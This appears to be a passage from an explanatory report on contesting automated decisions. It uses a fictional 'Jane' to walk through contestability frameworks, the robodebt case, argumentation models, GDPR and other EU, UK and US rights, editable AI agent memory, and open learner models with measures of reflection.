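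Tools for scrutiny cover the whole system, and outsiders can use them too. The city might publish how it tested the software, how often the software makes mistakes and how it compares with human wardens. Jane cannot tell from one fine whether the cars visit poorer districts twice as often as richer ones, but a residents' group with the route records could find out.

The six practices start before the city buys anything. Officials assess the likely harms and make contestability a requirement for the system. Drivers and residents can then dispute design choices, such as whether four minutes counts as parking, while those choices are still open. In the framework, this practice is called "agonistic", a term from political theory for treating conflict as a normal and useful part of public life. The argument has to continue, because a single consultation can easily become a formality.

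During development, the builders test the system and collect feedback from the people who will run it and those it will affect. After launch, they monitor it and treat appeals as evidence about its performance. If 300 drivers successfully appeal against fines from the same street, the city should check the sign there. The remaining practices are training, so that staff and the public understand the system's limits, and oversight by outside bodies. These bodies may inspect material the city has good reason to keep confidential.

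The framework draws on few academic papers, and many of their proposals had never been tested in practice. It also doesn't rank the five features by priority, so a city could adopt four of them, leave out intervention requests, and give Jane no way to get her fine cancelled.

Alfrink and colleagues had warned that practitioners may interpret design principles differently from the people who wrote them and produce designs that oppose the original intent. They examined how practitioners would interpret the ideas in five workshops, each combined with a focus group. The 18 participants used the infographic to redesign an existing public AI system and produced ten concept designs. The infographic also conveyed a metaphor, the "Agonistic Arena", which presents a public system as a place where opponents can argue productively. It comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who values open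 disagreement above consensus. The researchers identified two competing metaphors, which they called the Black Box and the Sovereign. The workshops produced only early concepts, so they provide no evidence on whether a challenge to one of these systems would succeed.

### When an appeal changes only one case

Australia's "robodebt" scheme had a working appeals route, but it was not enough. The scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and sent debt notices to people it calculated had been overpaid. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) reports that the scheme became fully automated in 2016 and that many of the debts were based on averaged income.

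Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging their income over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. The system may then treat benefits they were entitled to as an overpayment.

The notices pressed people to prove that they did not owe the money, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Some went to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole scheme. Lyons and colleagues write that the government kept using the scheme for everyone else, and only conceded that it was unlawful after a class action. Many of those affected never challenged their notices.

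Collins and colleagues compare this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system wrongly accused up to 26,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2019. It used a second nationality as one indicator of possible fraud. Both systems mostly affected people with low incomes, who were less likely to challenge the government and less able to afford a legal case.

The same paper compares contesting a decision with repairing a machine. Farmers could replace a part in some John Deere tractors, but the tractor would not run until a certified technician had approved the repair with the company's software. Individual farmers used pirated software, and groups of them eventually sued. The comparison supports the idea that people in the same position should pool their knowledge and act together. It gives weaker support for the idea that people are entitled to contest a decision, because a farmer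 owns the tractor, whereas a benefit claimant has to rely on a right against the state.

Robodebt is strong evidence that an appeals route is not enough. Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence, after lawful design, consultation and independent oversight. They also cite research by the AI Now Institute, which found governments citing their appeals processes as a reason to resist reform. A successful appeal needs to trigger a check of similar cases, or the organisation can lose appeals one at a time and continue as before.

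### Contesting as a change of weights

Some computer scientists have tried to make the dispute itself computable. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) represents a decision as a graph of arguments. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before other arguments affect it. Links show where one argument supports or attacks another, and each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it counts. Contesting the outcome means finding new weights that give the main argument a different strength.

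In the example of Jane's fine, the main argument is "fine the driver", with a base score of 0.5. The city issues a fine if the argument's final strength is above 0.5. Three other arguments affect that strength.

| Argument | Effect on "fine the driver" | Strength | Weight | Strength × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van stood in a permit bay | Supports | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Jane was unloading | Attacks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
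| A branch hid the sign | Attacks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The paper covers several ways to combine such numbers. One of them, DF-QuAD, is easy to do by hand. It subtracts each value in the last column from 1, multiplies the results for the attacking arguments, does the same for the supporting ones, and takes the difference:

A = (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.30) − (1 − 0.72) = 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14.

If A is positive, it moves the base score B towards 1, giving a final strength of B + (1 − B) × A. If A is negative, it moves B towards 0, giving B + B × A. Here, the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57, so Jane gets the fine.

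To escape it, Jane needs to bring the strength down to 0.5, which means making A zero. If only the weight w of "Jane was unloading" changes, it must satisfy (1 − 0.8w) × 0.7 = 0.28, so w = 0.75. Jane therefore has to persuade the city that unloading should count 50% more than it does now. Alternatively, the city could lower the weight of "the van stood in a permit bay" from 0.8 to about 0.64.

Changing the weights can only move the strength between 0.04 and 0.95. It is 0.04 if the two attacks count fully and the support not at all, and 0.95 in the opposite case. Yin and colleagues prove that, for graphs without loops, the weights can produce every value between the two extremes. To get below 0.04, Jane would need a new argument or different scores for the existing ones.

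Their algorithm measures how sensitive the result is to each weight, then adjusts all the weights in small steps, changing the most influential ones most. In Jane's case, it would set the weights to roughly 0.70 for the bay, 0.56 for the unloading and 0.54 for the sign. The researchers tested it on randomly generated graphs, including some with 10 to 100 arguments that imitated recommender systems. In that experiment, it always reached the target, and the median time was below 0.12 seconds. Each target was the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution always existed.

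These tests show that a computer can find suitable weights quickly, but the method cannot determine which change is fair. The smallest single change in Jane's case makes standing in a permit bay count for less, which could let off drivers who were not unloading anything. In one of the paper's examples, a film recommender's user thinks a film's score should be 0.3 instead of 0.827. The user's preference is a good enough reason to change the weights there, and doing so resembles editing a profile. But Jane's wish to avoid a fine does not justify changing the weights for every driver.

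The method is more useful for stating precisely how far the two sides disagree about a rule, such as how much unloading should count. If Jane says that the photograph shows somebody else's van, changing the weights would be the wrong remedy. The method also helps her only if she understands the arguments. Some neural networks can be written as argument graphs in which each artificial neuron is an argument, but Jane could hardly object to a neuron that means nothing to her.

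### Scoring how contestable a system is

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rate how contestable a whole system is. Its Contestability Assessment Score runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight properties, which an organisation assesses with a questionnaire. The score is a weighted sum of the eight results, each divided by its maximum possible value.

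One example is hospital software that examines chest X-rays for disease and highlights the areas of the image that led to its prediction. Clinicians can challenge the result, but patients have no formal way to appeal, and nobody tells them they have a right to contest it.

| Property | Maximum | Weight | Hospital's result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How explainable the model is | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.150 |
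| Who can contest | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.060 |
| How well records allow decisions to be traced | 10 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.120 |
| Whether challenges lead to changes in the system | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Independence of audits | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.050 |
| How easy it is to contest | 10 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.014 |
| Users' rating of the explanations | 50 | 0.07 | 25 | 0.035 |
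| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

The hospital gets more than half marks although patients cannot contest their diagnoses, partly because the scales are coarse. Moreira and colleagues call the hospital's safeguards minimal, but the scale for safeguards has only two scores, 0 for none and 1 for some, so the hospital gets full marks on it.

The weights are a bigger problem. Explainability counts for 0.30, while who can contest a decision and how easily they can do so together count for 0.19. A hospital with a fully transparent model, perfect records and top ratings for its explanations would score 0.49 from those three properties alone, even if it allowed no challenges. The proposed improvements show the same imbalance. The changes described in the paper as highly feasible include a formal appeals process, but together they raise the score only to 0.622 and leave the result for who can contest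 unchanged. A more demanding set of changes raises the score to 0.927, but that total includes full marks for who can contest, although the listed result is 1 out of 2. With the listed result, the total would be 0.867.

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective, and they let users add properties or change the weights while keeping the same order of priority. They gave explainability the most weight because other properties depend on it. People struggle to challenge a decision they don't understand. But the results are added together, so strength in one property can make up for the complete absence of another, which represents dependence poorly. Their mathematical definition of contestability, earlier in the paper, handles this better because it includes the rate at which challenges succeed for the group that does worst. That rate would be zero or close to it for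 the hospital's patients, who have no formal way to appeal, but the eight-part score leaves it out.

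## Legal rights to see, correct and challenge automated judgements

A person refused by software may have legal rights against the organisation that used it, even if the system wasn't designed to be contestable. In Europe, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the idea is older. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 turned that into a more general right.

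Suppose Jane applies online to a bank in the EU for a loan of €8,000. A credit bureau's model puts her probability of repaying at 74 per cent. The bank's software refuses anyone below 80 per cent, and it rejects Jane two minutes later. The bureau's file includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name. The model also lowers Jane's score because she has moved house three times in four years. She moved because she is a nurse on short contracts. Jane disputes the bill, which is a question of fact. She also disputes the inference from her moves and wants the bank to reverse its decision. Each of her rights under the GDPR helps with part of her complaint.

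| Right | The unpaid bill (fact) | The effect of her moves (inference) | The refusal (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | She can see the entry | She can see the score and learn how her moves affected it | She can learn how the score led to it |
| Rectification | The bureau must correct it | She can add an explanation, but the score may stay the same | Nothing changes until the bank decides again |
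| Human intervention and contesting | She can point out the error | She can argue that the inference does not fit her | The bank must deal with her challenge, but may refuse her again |
| Complaint to a regulator or court | They can order a correction | They can rule on whether the bureau used her data lawfully | They can find the decision unlawful, but she has no general right to a loan |

### Finding out what happened

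Under Article 15, Jane can ask both the bank and the bureau for a copy of her personal data, and they normally have a month to reply. If the decision was fully automated, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The court ruled that people are entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, explained in a way they can understand. A complicated formula would not meet that standard because most people could not follow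 it, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

The bureau could tell Jane that her score would have been 83 per cent without the phone bill, or 78 per cent if the model had ignored her moves. She would then know that correcting the bill alone could get her the loan, but that persuading the bureau to disregard her moves would not be enough.

Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must put that claim to the relevant authority or court, which weighs it against the person's right to an explanation. In May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

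### Correcting a fact or an inference

Article 16 gives Jane the right to have the bureau correct the phone bill. The bureau must normally also tell the organisations that received the wrong entry, so the bank should hear about the correction. But the article does not require the bank to run her application again.

Jane's moves are harder to challenge because the record of them is correct. She objects to what the model inferred from them, and a forecast is difficult to prove wrong. Even if she repaid another loan in full, a forecast of 74 per cent would not necessarily have been mistaken. Article 16 also lets people complete an incomplete record, so she could add that she moved for work. The bureau could store that statement without letting it affect her score.

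Earlier rulings had left people with limited power over conclusions about them. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data. In 2017, it ruled that a trainee accountant's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data, but that candidates could not use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers.

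Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law focuses on the data organisations collect, although people may suffer more from what organisations infer. They proposed a right covering inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant to the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

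Under that proposal, the bureau could not defend Jane's score just by proving that frequent movers default more. It would also have to justify counting moves against someone whose job requires them. This would fill a gap, because neither access nor rectification tests whether an inference is fair. But "reasonable" is vague. A bureau and a nurse may agree on all the statistics and still disagree about whether lenders should use them, so a regulator or court would have to develop standards case by case. The 2025 ruling on explanations makes questionable inferences easier to find, but it did not create the proposed right.

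### Contesting the decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision is still covered if a human merely approves every score. European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". But if a bank employee had properly considered Jane's file before refusing her, she could still see and correct her data but would have no right under Article 22 to contest the result.

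Splitting the work between two companies once left a gap in legal protection. The bureau could argue that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say that it did not know how the number was calculated. In December 2023, the Court of Justice closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau (C-634/21). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Jane can therefore exercise her rights against the bureau as well as the bank.

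Organisations may make such decisions only if the decisions are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody contests a decision. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* described the largest case discussed here. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between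 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had also told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. The fine does not repay the drivers' lost income, which they would have to claim separately.

The regulation does not explain what contesting a decision adds to human intervention. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) shows that a literal reading leads to a paradox. If Jane asks for human intervention and an employee properly reconsiders her case, the decision is no longer solely automated, so she may lose her right to contest it. If she contests it instead, the bank might let software decide her challenge, leaving her with a second automated decision to contest.

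Sarra avoids the paradox by ranking the rights by strength. The right to contest is at the top and can include all the others, such as information and human intervention. The word "contest" comes from *litis contestatio*, the stage of a Roman lawsuit at which the parties defined the dispute that a judge would decide. Sarra concludes that an organisation must offer something like a hearing, in which the person can present arguments and evidence and get an impartial decision. An employee who only checks that the software worked correctly has intervened, but has not dealt with the person's challenge. Jane would also need an explanation, because she cannot argue against reasons she does not know.

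The Court of Justice has since supported part of this argument. In Dun & Bradstreet, it linked the right to an explanation to people's ability to express their view and contest the decision. But Article 22 does not mention a hearing or set rules of evidence. It also leaves the bank to judge a complaint against itself, which makes Sarra's impartial decision hard to achieve inside the organisation.

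Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, raised the same concern about companies whose interests differ from their users', as the University of Melbourne's Pursuit reported in *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021). Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should adopt a right to contest, based on its tradition of due process. They classified possible designs by whether the law sets precise rules or broad standards, and by whether it only provides a procedure or also gives people substantive rights. Article 22(3) is a broad standard that leaves most of the procedure to the organisation. A precise rule might give the bank 30 days to answer Jane, and a substantive right might require it to withdraw any refusal based on another person's debt. Precise rules are easier to enforce but may not suit decisions as different as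 a loan and a deactivated account.

### An amendment still under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would have replaced a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may use them. That would have weakened the case for treating the article as a prohibition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the Council, which represents national governments, had dropped the change from its first compromise text.

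The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. In *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, Duball reported in late November that negotiations between the institutions had not begun. The responsible commissioner hoped for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to a member of Parliament expected it to take longer than the February target. Article 22 stays as it is until the institutions agree.

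Rights other than Article 22 are also at stake. Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

### Loans, high-risk AI and online platforms

Jane may have a stronger claim under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers only credit, but it applies to assessments that involve automated processing even if a human also took part, so applicants don't have to prove that no human was properly involved. They can ask the lender for a clear explanation, express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

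The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It also covers decisions in which a human took part, but provides no right to a correction or a new decision.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It was originally due to apply from August 2026. In June, the Council gave final approval to amendments simplifying the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* postponed certain duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the main duties on high-risk systems, but it depends on the same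 classification, so people may struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

The Digital Services Act applies to online services such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would not help Jane with the bank. If a marketplace removed her listing or suspended her account, it would have to give her reasons and, unless it was a small company, at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software. She could also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision would not bind the platform.

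The same law gives people some control over recommendations. Platforms must describe the main factors behind them and let users switch between options if there are several. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. This lets people avoid recommendations based on a wrong inference, but does not correct the inference. If a video platform wrongly infers that someone gambles, they can turn profiling off, but they then also lose the recommendations that suited them. Mynews would probably fall outside these rules if it recommended only its own articles.

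### Britain and the United States

Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions automatically, with tighter restrictions when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Jane would therefore keep most of her individual rights if she lived in London. The change matters more for people who never object, because the bank no longer needs one of the three EU justifications for an ordinary automated refusal.

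American law provides a detailed procedure for correcting facts. A lender that refuses Jane must give her its main reasons or tell her how to get them. If it relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau, and she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days. When she disputes the phone bill, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete information that is wrong or that it cannot verify, so Jane does not have to prove beyond doubt that the debt is someone else's. If the bureau keeps the entry, she can add a short statement to her file.

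This procedure gives her little help with the inference or the outcome. The bureau investigates whether the bill is hers, not whether it is sensible to penalise people for moving. The lender generally has no duty to reconsider her application after a correction, so she may have to apply again.

Some states have gone further. From January 2027, California will require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, and to explain on request how they used it. People will often be able to opt out, but a business may instead offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers, so a rejected job applicant may gain more from these rules than Jane. In 2024 Colorado passed a law giving people the right to get reasons for a decision, correct their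 data and appeal, with human review where feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025.

### What administrative law teaches

Governments made important decisions about individuals long before they used software, and administrative law developed ways to challenge those decisions. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) looked to the Australian system for lessons.

Good practice in Australia is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond before it becomes final. If the bank had told Jane that it was about to refuse her a loan because of a phone bill, she could have corrected the mistake first. EU data protection law puts more emphasis on what happens after the decision.

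People who can appeal may also request a statement of reasons, which sets out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Jane could use the findings to dispute the bill and the reasons to dispute the effect of her moves. AlgoSoc's *Reconciling legal and technical approaches to reasoned and contestable administrative algorithmic decision-making*, which describes a Dutch research project, adds that courts need reasons to review a decision. It notes that some algorithms may be too complex to explain fully, which makes it uncertain how much explanation public bodies can be required to give.

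Australian law also distinguishes two kinds of review. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, law and policy and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the original process was lawful, and can order the decision-maker to decide again. If the bank followed a lawful process but misjudged Jane's moves, only a merits review would help her. Article 22(3) does not specify which kind people should get.

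Two public cases show what can happen without these protections. Schools in Houston evaluated teachers, and in some cases ended their contracts, using a statistical system whose method the company behind it kept secret. In 2017, teachers and their union won a ruling on their argument that they could not meaningfully challenge the results without more information. In 2020, Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades after the pandemic stopped exams. Critics complained that students had no way to appeal, and protests led the government to use teachers' assessments instead. The Houston teachers could rely on a constitutional right to due process because their employer was public. Jane has no such right against a private bank, so legislators would have to create similar duties by statute.

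### A right to edit an AI agent's memory

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision, often store what they infer about that user. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators require developers to let users inspect and edit this memory. They analysed 22 agent systems and identified six interface features that regulators could require. The memory feature would let users add, change or delete entries, and developers could not put the controls deep in a settings menu.

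The proposal would turn Kay's idea of a scrutable user model into a legal requirement. The GDPR already gives people rights over personal data a company stores in an agent's memory, but exercising them by written request may take a month. With an editor, Jane could immediately delete her assistant's mistaken inference that she is in debt. Feng and colleagues argue that this would protect private information, let people correct wrong inferences and reduce the advantage agents gain from holding information their users lack.

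Many developers already have an incentive to provide such features because they make agents easier to use. Feng and colleagues still want rules, so that companies cannot remove the features when they become inconvenient. But they advise regulators to start with features that developers have little reason to offer, such as a display showing whether an agent's isolated working environment is still secure. Editable memory may therefore not be among the first features to regulate. They also recommend that national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators check that the required controls work as expected.

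The right would apply only to the agent's own memory, so Jane could not use it to delete a copy that her assistant had already sent to a lender.

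## Using the model to prompt reflection, and how reflection is measured

According to a third view of user models, reading what an AI agent's memory contains about them may be worthwhile for people if it makes them think, even if they don't use their right to edit the agent's inferences. This view developed in teaching, where changing what the pupil understands matters more than changing the record.

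In a 1988 paper on "bypassing" the problem of student modelling, John Self, a British researcher on artificial intelligence in education, proposed that programs show students their models, partly to prompt them to reflect on the contents and partly to drop the pretence that the program understood them perfectly. Self thought that no program could work out everything a student believes from a handful of answers, but that it could avoid much of that work by asking students what they thought and by not diagnosing problems it couldn't treat. Bull, in *Open Learner Models*, also credits Self with arguing that students have a right to access their own data.

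Susan Bull took up the proposal in her doctoral thesis, *Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning* (1997). She treats using a model to promote reflection as separate from whether a program can model learners well. If the two are separate, even a rough model could be worth showing.

### Arguing with the model

Bull's program, Mr Collins, taught learners where to put pronouns in European Portuguese. The program has only twelve rules for this, but learners break them in many ways. When twelve learners translated "The girls will see it at the cinema", they produced six versions, and only two learners were right. Among those who put the pronoun after the verb, one had forgotten that it goes inside the verb in the future tense, while another thought the sentence was probably in the present. Their mistakes looked much the same on paper, but the learners could explain the difference.

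The program Mr Collins asked learners how sure they were of their answers, from "very unsure" to "very sure", and displayed this beside its own estimate of what they knew. If the two differed, either the learner or the program could start a discussion. Suppose Jane is learning Portuguese, has misplaced the pronoun in three future-tense sentences, and was very sure each time. She uses a menu to challenge the program's low estimate. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, describe how this kind of negotiation can continue. If the two estimates are close, the program can offer a compromise. Jane can report that she has studied the rule since her last session, or that she has forgotten something she used to know. The program can also ask her to take a short test before it changes its estimate.

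Jane has to give reasons, and Bull expected this to prompt most of the reflection. Psychologists had already studied "self-explanation", in which students explain a correct worked example to themselves, but users of Mr Collins might be defending a mistake. If Jane tries to explain why the pronoun belongs after the verb and can't, she learns something about her own knowledge that she might not have learned from a low score.

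STyLE-OLM, a later system, allowed for arguments that end without agreement. Dimitrova and Brna (2016), in *From Interactive Open Learner Modelling to Intelligent Mentoring*, describe how it was used to diagnose a learner's knowledge of finance concepts, in a project on learning technical terms in a foreign language. The learner and the program communicated through diagrams of concepts and the relations between them, following "dialogue games", or rules for what each side may do at a given point in a conversation. The program could keep different views of the learner's beliefs. If a learner insisted that a bond is a kind of share, for example, the program could record that claim without accepting it, and either side could return to it later.

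There is some evidence that discussing a user model helps people reflect more than only viewing it. CALMsystem showed children aged 10 and 11 their own ratings of how well they understood science topics, alongside the program's ratings. Some children could only view the ratings, while others could also discuss them with a chatbot. Over two sessions, both groups became significantly better at judging their own knowledge, and the children with the chatbot improved significantly more. Bull and Kay quote messages such as "I have changed my mind about my beliefs". The children who talked to the chatbot probably also spent longer thinking about their ratings, which may explain part of the difference.

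### Measuring reflection

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, so researchers measure what reflection ought to improve, what people write, or what they report.

In education, the usual measure is the accuracy of self-assessment. Students say how confident they are in each answer, and researchers compare that with the result. Al-Shanfari, Demmans Epp and colleagues (2020), in *Visualising alignment to support students’ judgment of confidence in open learner models*, use a measure called bias. If confidence and performance on each of n questions both run from 0 to 1, then

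bias = Σ(confidence − performance) / n.

A positive result means the student is overconfident, and a negative one means the student is underconfident. *Supporting knowledge monitoring ability*, by Somyürek, Brusilovsky and Guerra, uses another measure, the knowledge monitoring assessment (KMA), which counts correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose Jane takes a ten-question test and predicts for each question whether she can solve it.

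| | Jane said she could solve it | Jane said she could not |
|---|---|---|
| She got it right | a = 4 | b = 2 |
| She got it wrong | c = 2 | d = 2 |

KMA = ((a + d) − (b + c)) / n = (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin for every prediction would average zero, so Jane is only a little better than chance. But she expected six right answers and got six, so her bias is zero. Her two overconfident predictions cancelled out her two underconfident ones.

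KMA has a different flaw. A student who knows nothing about a subject can say "no" to all ten questions, get all ten wrong and score a perfect 1. Somyürek and colleagues saw this on a database course. Students who could not answer any questions at the start had an average KMA of 0.45, which fell to 0.31 by the end of the study, probably because they had learned enough to be unsure. A student can also get a good bias score by being cautious. One student Al-Shanfari and colleagues interviewed avoided "very sure" in case the answer was wrong, mostly chose the middle options, and ended with a bias of 0.01.

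Neither measure captures reflection on aims or values. Jane may know precisely which pronoun rules she has mastered without ever having asked herself why she is learning Portuguese. To study that kind of reflection, researchers often analyse what people write or say. Rowanne Fleck and Geraldine Fitzpatrick set out five levels of reflection in a 2010 paper on designing for it. The examples here imagine Jane looking at her Mynews profile.

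| Level | What the person does | What Jane might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Reports what happened | "I read eleven stories about scandals this week." |
| Reflective description | Gives a reason | "I read them on the bus because they're short." |
| Dialogic reflection | Looks for relationships and other explanations | "Maybe I choose them, or maybe they're just at the top of the page." |
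| Transformative reflection | Comes to see or do things differently | "I've been avoiding economic news because it worries me, and I want to stop." |
| Critical reflection | Considers wider social or ethical questions | "What happens to an election if everyone gets the news they click on?" |

This coding distinguishes kinds of thought that a test score does not, but it depends on people expressing them. A quiet pupil may think hard and write one line. The way researchers ask also affects how much people write. In the Fitbit experiment, participants used about 15 words to explain why they wanted to walk more and about 112 to answer a later question on the website about why that mattered to them. The later question included an instruction to elaborate with three examples, so the answers were longer partly because participants followed instructions.

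Questionnaires are a quicker way to measure reflection. The Technology-Supported Reflection Inventory, which Marit Bentvelzen and colleagues published in 2021, has nine statements about whether a system helps people gain insight, explore their data and make comparisons. Designers can use it to compare two versions of an app, but it records people's opinions of the app, and they may overestimate what it did for them. Long and Aleven's results in *Students’ Understanding of Their Student Model* are a good reason for caution. Of 47 high school pupils who used a mathematics tutor, 32 said they reflected on what they had learned after each section, but their teacher believed that most of the pupils "just want to get it done and move on".

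More thinking is not always better. A pupil who sees a red bar every evening and concludes that they are hopeless at algebra is thinking about their own knowledge, but not in a way a teacher would want to encourage. Paul Trapnell and Jennifer Campbell's Rumination-Reflection Questionnaire (1999) distinguishes dwelling on threats, losses and past mistakes from thinking about oneself out of curiosity. It measures a person's general habits, so scores may not change during a short trial of an app, even if the app upsets people. The Reflection, Rumination and Thought in Technology scale (2024) instead measures the thoughts that a particular technology prompts.

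### What pupils do with skill bars

The pupils in Long and Aleven's survey had used Cognitive Tutor, a widely used teaching program, for at least three years. Its skill bars grow as pupils solve problems and turn gold when the program classifies a skill as mastered. Most of the pupils looked at the bars after every problem. If seeing the bars were enough to make pupils reflect, they should have known their own strengths well.

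The researchers asked 35 of the pupils, while they were logged out, about one skill that the program rated high and one that it rated low. On a seven-point scale, the pupils gave themselves an average of 4.97 for the high-rated skill and 5.16 for the low-rated one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some pupils may not have recognised the skills, because even the teacher found some of the names confusing. Only about a quarter could give an example of a problem that used the skill they were asked about.

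The survey also tested the idea that open models make people reflect when they disagree with what they see. Thirty of the 47 pupils said they sometimes disagreed with the bars. Of those, 63 per cent said they reflected after each section, compared with 76 per cent of the pupils who did not disagree. The difference was not significant, and it was the opposite of what the idea predicts. However, the pupils had no way to argue with the bars, so the result is not evidence against negotiation. Long and Aleven concluded that the convenience of the bars might even hinder thinking, and suggested asking pupils to assess themselves before showing them the program's estimate.

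Experiments with SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database query language, were more encouraging about simple displays. The program checks students' work against hundreds of rules but summarises the results in six bars. Each bar has a green part for what the student has shown they understand, a red part for what they have got wrong and a white part for material still to come. In an early experiment, students who could see the bars did no better overall on the final test than those who could not, but among weaker students, those who could see the bars did better. Mitrovic and Martin, who developed the tutor, again reported a benefit for less able students in later work, and found that open models could help students choose better problems.

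An effect that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be due to chance, but this one has a plausible explanation. Students who already know where their gaps are have little to gain from a bar that shows them. It may also matter that SQL-Tutor displayed the model when students were choosing their next problem and could act on it straight away. Cognitive Tutor normally chose the next problem for them.

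### Adding self-assessment

Al-Shanfari and colleagues tested whether students judge themselves more accurately when they see their confidence next to their results. They modified OLMlets, a program that shows students how well they have answered its questions, and offered it to 46 second-year engineering students preparing for a test on the programming language Java. The analysis covers the 32 who used it enough. They all rated their confidence after every question. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a version with ordinary skill bars or to one that also showed how closely their confidence matched their performance. In the second version, a bar's colour faded as confidence and performance diverged, and students could click to see each separately.

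The students worked through a set of 25 questions, and a second set became available a week later. On the first set, those with ordinary bars were overconfident, with an average bias of 0.11, while those who could see the match had a bias of −0.04. On the second set, the biases were −0.02 and −0.03, respectively. The extra display helped students judge themselves accurately sooner, but the others caught up. Both groups rated their confidence throughout, and that practice may have been enough to improve the others' accuracy.

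The paper also says that the display helped low-achieving students to perform better. Their median score rose from 58 to 74 per cent, but the median for low-achieving students with ordinary bars also rose by 16 points, from 52 to 68 per cent. The researchers had also defined low achievers by their scores on the first set, so some of them will have had a bad day and would have done better on the second set whatever they saw. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about learning, although it is good evidence about confidence.

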